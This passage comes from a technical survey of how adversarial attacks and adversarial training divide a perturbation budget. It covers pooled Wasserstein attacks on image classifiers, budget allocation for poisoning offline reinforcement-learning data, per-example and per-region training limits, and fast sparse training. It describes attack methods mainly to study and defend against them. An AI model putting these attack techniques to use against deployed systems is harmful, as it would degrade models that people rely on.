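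The method therefore gives each feature a penalty, which rises when the selected inputs use more than that feature's budget and falls when they use less. Changing an input is worthwhile only if its total penalty is below 1, the value of one more success. Making a yes-or-no choice for each input made this search unstable, so Koo and colleagues also tried two versions that gradually adjust each input's probability of selection. A final step picks the largest set of successful inputs that fits all the budgets.

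On 75 intensive-care records, both of these versions succeeded on an average of 19% more patients than an older method that minimizes both the size of the changes and the distance from the desired prediction. On 300 insurance records, their gains over it were 10% and 7% with the smallest budget, and 7% and 4% with the largest. The older method used up budget by making predictions more confident than necessary. In the insurance test, Koo and colleagues grouped the records by length and gave each group a share of the budget in proportion to its number of records, rather than pooling the budget across all of them.

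### Limiting the average change

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one collection of inputs has to move to become another. If $n$ inputs each change by $\delta_j$, their collection stays within a Wasserstein budget $\varepsilon$ whenever

$$\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \|\delta_j\|^p \right)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

With $p = 1$, this limits the average change, so an average of 2 over the five inputs gives a pooled total of 10. With $p = 2$, it limits the root mean square. The squares of 1, 2 and 3 sum to 14, which is below the allowed 5 × 4 = 20, so the attacker again flips three. As $p$ approaches infinity, the budget becomes the same limit for every input.

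Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, combine such a budget with an ordinary norm inside each image. The attack then divides its budget twice, first among images and then among pixels. If the norm inside each image is L-infinity, let $G_j$ be the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss for image $j$. For a small budget and $p = 2$, the best limit for that image is

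$$\varepsilon_j = \varepsilon \, \frac{G_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_k G_k^2}}$$

This is the proportional rule for an L2 budget, applied to images instead of pixels. If two images have gradient sums of 1 and 7, their root mean square is 5. With $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the first image gets a limit of 1.6/255 and the second 11.2/255.

The rule maximizes the average loss, not the number of errors. With the usual losses, the attack keeps assigning budget to images that the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues therefore use a margin-based loss that becomes flat once an image is misclassified, so the gradient is zero and the image receives no more budget.

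On networks from RobustBench, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks, with an equal limit of 8/255 per image. The pooled attack with a root mean square of 8/255 reduced it to 45.46%. With an L2 limit of 0.5, pooling reduced accuracy from 75.78% to 61.69%. These results depended on the choice of loss. With an ordinary margin loss, the pooled L-infinity attack left accuracy at 79.00%, even though a pooled attacker can always copy the equal division and so should never do worse.

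Sharing the budget between images makes attacks succeed more often, but it also makes some of the changes easier to see, because a limit on the average doesn't limit the change to any one image. If the attacker changes only one image in ten, a root mean square of 8/255 allows about 25/255 on each changed image.

### Pooled budgets in data poisoning

Data poisoning alters the data a system learns from, rather than the inputs it later receives. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu and Li, 2025) studies such attacks on agents that learn from a fixed record of past actions and rewards. Earlier attacks typically put the same limit on every sample they altered. Qiu and Li instead limit the sum of the squared changes over the whole dataset, which again leads to a proportional division of the budget.

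Their attack favours samples with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent expected and the value suggested by what happened next. These samples tend to influence learning more because the agent adjusts its estimates in proportion to the gap. This reasoning is approximate because a sample's influence also depends on factors the attack leaves out.

For a simulated walking robot, dividing a pooled budget among samples harmed the agent's performance more than a fixed limit per sample in 27 of 28 settings, although the paper's text says it did so in all 28. For three of the four learning algorithms, choosing samples with large errors mattered more than dividing the change unevenly among them. The paper also claims that the attack evades detection but reports no detection tests.

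### A different training limit for each example

Adversarial training normally uses an equal limit as well. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, argue that this teaches the network too little from images it already classifies confidently. They set the limit for image $i$ to

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon \, e^{\alpha m_i}$$

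where $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and $m_i$ is the margin computed from class probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. With $\alpha$ = 0.58, their setting for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image with a margin of 0.9 gets a limit of 13.5/255. One on the boundary gets 8/255, and a misclassified image with a margin of −0.5 gets 6/255.

In a two-class linear classifier, lowering an image's raw-score margin from 0 to −1 raises the usual training loss by 0.62, but lowering the margin from 3 to 2 raises the loss by only 0.08. The more confidently classified image, with a margin of 3, therefore needs a larger change to have a similar effect on training. Fakorede and colleagues present this pattern as a theorem, but it need not hold for a neural network, whose margin can fall faster for one image than for another.

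On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.95% to 49.96%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.10% to 83.78%. On a larger network, robust accuracy rose from 51.92% to 54.16%. An earlier method called MMA, which searches for the smallest change that flips each training image, reached 44.52% on the larger network.

The uneven division may not explain the whole gain. The network trained at a limit of 4/255 for the first 80 of its 110 passes through the data, and the later limits probably averaged more than 8/255. A second version, which measures confidence differently and never lowers a limit below 8/255, reached 50.01% on the ResNet-18, so giving misclassified images smaller limits seems to add little.

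These tests used equal limits, so they don't show whether the method helps against a pooled attacker. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, train against that attacker directly. Each image's share of the budget depends on the gradients of the entire training set, which change whenever the network does, so they estimate the overall gradient size from a random tenth of the data and keep a running average. They then give each batch of images a budget in proportion to its own gradients.

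Training this way from scratch while also preserving robustness to equal limits would take a lot of computation, so they briefly retrain networks that are already robust. They report better robustness to pooled attacks and about the same robustness to equal limits. The gains were smaller for networks originally trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

### A different training limit for each region

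The perturbation limit used in training can also vary within an image. In an initial experiment in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided CIFAR-10 images into quarters and set the limit at 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. Moving the lower limit from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78% and robust accuracy from 46.75% to 47.69%.

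The two trained networks had the same average limit, 10.5/255, and differed only in where the limit was higher or lower. The experiment suggests that this placement can matter, though it compares only two networks. It doesn't show that an uneven limit is better than an even one, because neither network had an even limit of 10.5/255.

Their full method, PART, chooses the regions separately for each image. After 20 passes of ordinary adversarial training, it uses a heat map to find the areas that most influence the network's answer. The limit stays at 8/255 in those areas and drops to 7/255 elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.58% to 83.42%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed, going from 41.63% to 41.74%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, clean accuracy rose from 91.06% to 93.14%.

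Training with smaller perturbations usually makes clean images easier to classify, so part of this gain may come from reducing the total perturbation rather than from choosing the right regions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a stronger uneven attack, with limits of 12/255 in the highlighted areas and 8/255 elsewhere. Under this attack, accuracy was 37.73% with PART and 37.67% with ordinary adversarial training, which is no real difference.

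### Training against changes to a few pixels

Sparse adversarial training uses an L0 budget, so the training attacks change a few pixels completely. The sAT and sTRADES networks, which GRS and the sparse ensemble attacked earlier, were trained this way on 20-step attacks. Those attacks are slow, so *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* examines training with single-step attacks.

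Cutting sAT's attack to one step reduced robust accuracy against 20-pixel changes from 36.2% to 0.0%. The one-step attack had stopped producing difficult examples. In one test, the network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images changed by the attack. Shrinking these changes didn't make the examples harder, since accuracy never fell below 69.1% at any size tested. The attack was changing the wrong pixels, so existing remedies that adjust the size of the change had little effect.

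Sparse training is also difficult because a small adjustment to the network can move the strongest attack to completely different pixels, which makes the gradient for the next adjustment change abruptly. The paper's bound on this change grows with the distance between the old perturbation and the new one. On CIFAR-10, two perturbations within an L2 budget of 0.5 are at most 1 apart in L2 distance, and two within an L-infinity budget of 8/255 are at most about 3.5 apart. Two perturbations that each completely change 120 pixels, the number used to train sAT, can be almost 27 apart.

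This distance can't be the whole explanation, because the paper found a rougher loss than under the other norms even with a budget of one pixel, where two perturbations are at most about 2.4 apart.

Two changes make the loss smoother. Soft labels set the target for the true class below 100%, so the loss changes less sharply when the network changes. A trade-off loss combines the losses on attacked and clean images. By itself, the trade-off loss raised one-step robust accuracy only from 0.0% to 2.6%, while soft labels raised it to 29.3%.

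The best one-step method combined both with random noise on the training images. The noise may help by spreading changes to more pixels. This method reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training, while a 20-step version with the same additions reached 65.5% after 5 hours and 22 minutes.

### What an equal limit says about a pooled attacker

Suppose a proof guarantees that a share $a$ of all inputs stays correctly classified under any change of up to $r$. Flipping one of those inputs takes more than $r$. An attacker whose average change is at most $b$ can therefore flip no more than a share $b/r$ of the inputs, which leaves an accuracy of at least

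$$a - \frac{b}{r}$$

With $a$ = 60% and $r$ = 8/255, an average budget of 2/255 leaves at least 35%. At an average of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, so the guarantee is uninformative. If the budget limits the root mean square, $(b/r)^2$ replaces $b/r$. This makes the guarantee stronger for small budgets (53.75% at 2/255), but it is still uninformative once $b$ reaches $r$.

Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at an equal limit but very different accuracy when the budget is pooled. In the five-input example, three inputs withstand a limit of 2. Suppose a second network has smallest successful changes of 1, 2, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.1. Three of its inputs also withstand a limit of 2, but flipping all five takes a total of only 9.3. With a pooled total of 10, the first network still classifies two inputs correctly and the second classifies none correctly.

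The distances found by a minimum-norm attack can distinguish such networks. Adding them from smallest to largest until the pooled budget runs out gives the number of inputs that budget can flip. The true number may be higher, because the attack can miss the smallest successful change to an input.

Bai and colleagues also derive a lower estimate of accuracy from the gradients, without running a full attack. It takes at most about 1.5 seconds per 100 images, compared with roughly 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack, but it is reliable only for small budgets. With an equal limit of 8/255, the estimate for some networks was higher than the accuracy measured with AutoAttack, so it isn't a guarantee at that size.
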